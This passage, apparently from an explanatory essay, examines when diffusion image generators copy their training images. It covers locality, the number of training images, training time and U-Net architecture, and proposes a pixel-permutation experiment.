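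A network can avoid copying its training images without locality. Levine and Weiss also trained fully connected networks that passed the image through a narrow layer. With 1,000 units in that layer, the network reproduced its training faces. With 500 or 100 it did not, though the faces lost detail. Locality may help new images look right, but it was not enough for that either. When Levine and Weiss restricted simple polynomial denoisers to patches, the results were still poor.

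These comparisons rely on visual inspection and a very small training set. With so few images, a network is close to the point where it starts copying them, and small changes in its structure may matter more there than they would with millions of images.

### More data, and more time

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of U-Nets on non-overlapping sets of face images, varying the size of the sets from 1 to 100,000. With up to 100 images, each network reproduced its own training set. With 1,000, the generated faces resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, two networks given the same starting noise generated nearly identical faces, which did not closely resemble any image in either training set.

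By then the networks had learned something common to both sets, and it hardly mattered which photographs each had been trained on. Locality may help explain this, since two collections of faces show different people but contain much the same small patches. We cannot tell from this result how much of the agreement comes from the architecture, because both networks in a pair had the same one.

Whether an image generator copies its training images depends on training time as well as the number of images. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* varied the training set from 2,048 to 16,384 images and the U-Net from 3 million to 201 million parameters. Networks first generated new images and later began to copy training images. The number of steps before copying began was proportional to the number of training images and inversely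 proportional to the batch size, so copying began after roughly the same number of passes through the data. A generator trained on hundreds of millions of images may never make enough passes to start copying. According to the paper, this largely settles why practical diffusion models don't memorise, and the more important open question is what they learn before memorisation would begin.

Larger networks began to copy sooner, but their best images before that point were closer to real ones. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also improved the best images. A simple ratio of network size to data cannot predict the outcome, because more data and more parameters both improve quality, but more data delays copying while more parameters make it start sooner. The usual quality scores did not show when copying began, because copies of training images are as close to the test set as a whole as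 good new images are.

These results weaken any explanation in which the architecture alone prevents copying. The same U-Net can make new images after some training and copies of its training images after more, much as the CNNs in the random-label experiment could fit either true or random labels. This U-Net had attention layers, however, so its locality was not strict. Kamb and Ganguli's formula describes a network that has reached the best solution its constraints allow. If practical generators stop training long before they reach theirs, their originality may depend as much on the order in which they learn as on what they can represent.

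### Separating two causes of the same behaviour

Convolutional filters read neighbouring pixels, which are also the most informative ones in photographs. Either the architecture or the data could therefore explain why a CNN trained on photographs denoises locally, and observing that it does so cannot show which is responsible. The transformer behaves similarly on CIFAR-10, so convolution is not necessary for locality. Convolution may still contribute to locality in a CNN, because either cause might be sufficient by itself. Fully connected classifiers can also learn local filters from suitable images, although CNNs have them from the start.

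Experiments are more informative when they separate what suits the architecture from what suits the data. The planted W experiment does this, but it could work only because the U-Net's outputs can depend on the whole image. Kamb and Ganguli's ResNet could not have used parts of the letter outside its 17×17 region, whatever the data. In these networks, the architecture limits which pixels an output can depend on, and the data influence which of those pixels the network uses.

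Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that networks trained on photographs remove noise by keeping some wave-like patterns, which follow the contours and smooth areas of each image, and suppressing others. To look for another kind of mismatch, they then trained networks on artificial images for which a different method is best. The networks came close to that method but still kept some unneeded wave patterns. Since the training images did not favour these patterns, the preference must come from the architecture or the training procedure. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) points to the architecture, since it finds such patterns in convolutional U-Nets but apparently not in diffusion transformers.

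A sharper test would be to train a U-Net on images whose pixels have all been reordered in the same fixed way, the change that removed the CNN's lead on Fashion-MNIST. The correlations move with the pixels, so the Wiener filter for the reordered images is the old filter with its pixels relabelled, and it removes noise equally well. If the data alone determine which pixels a network uses, the U-Net should use the same ones as before, now scattered across the frame, and generate equally good pictures once the original order is restored. If its pictures got worse, the drop in quality would measure how much the convolutional structure had contributed.
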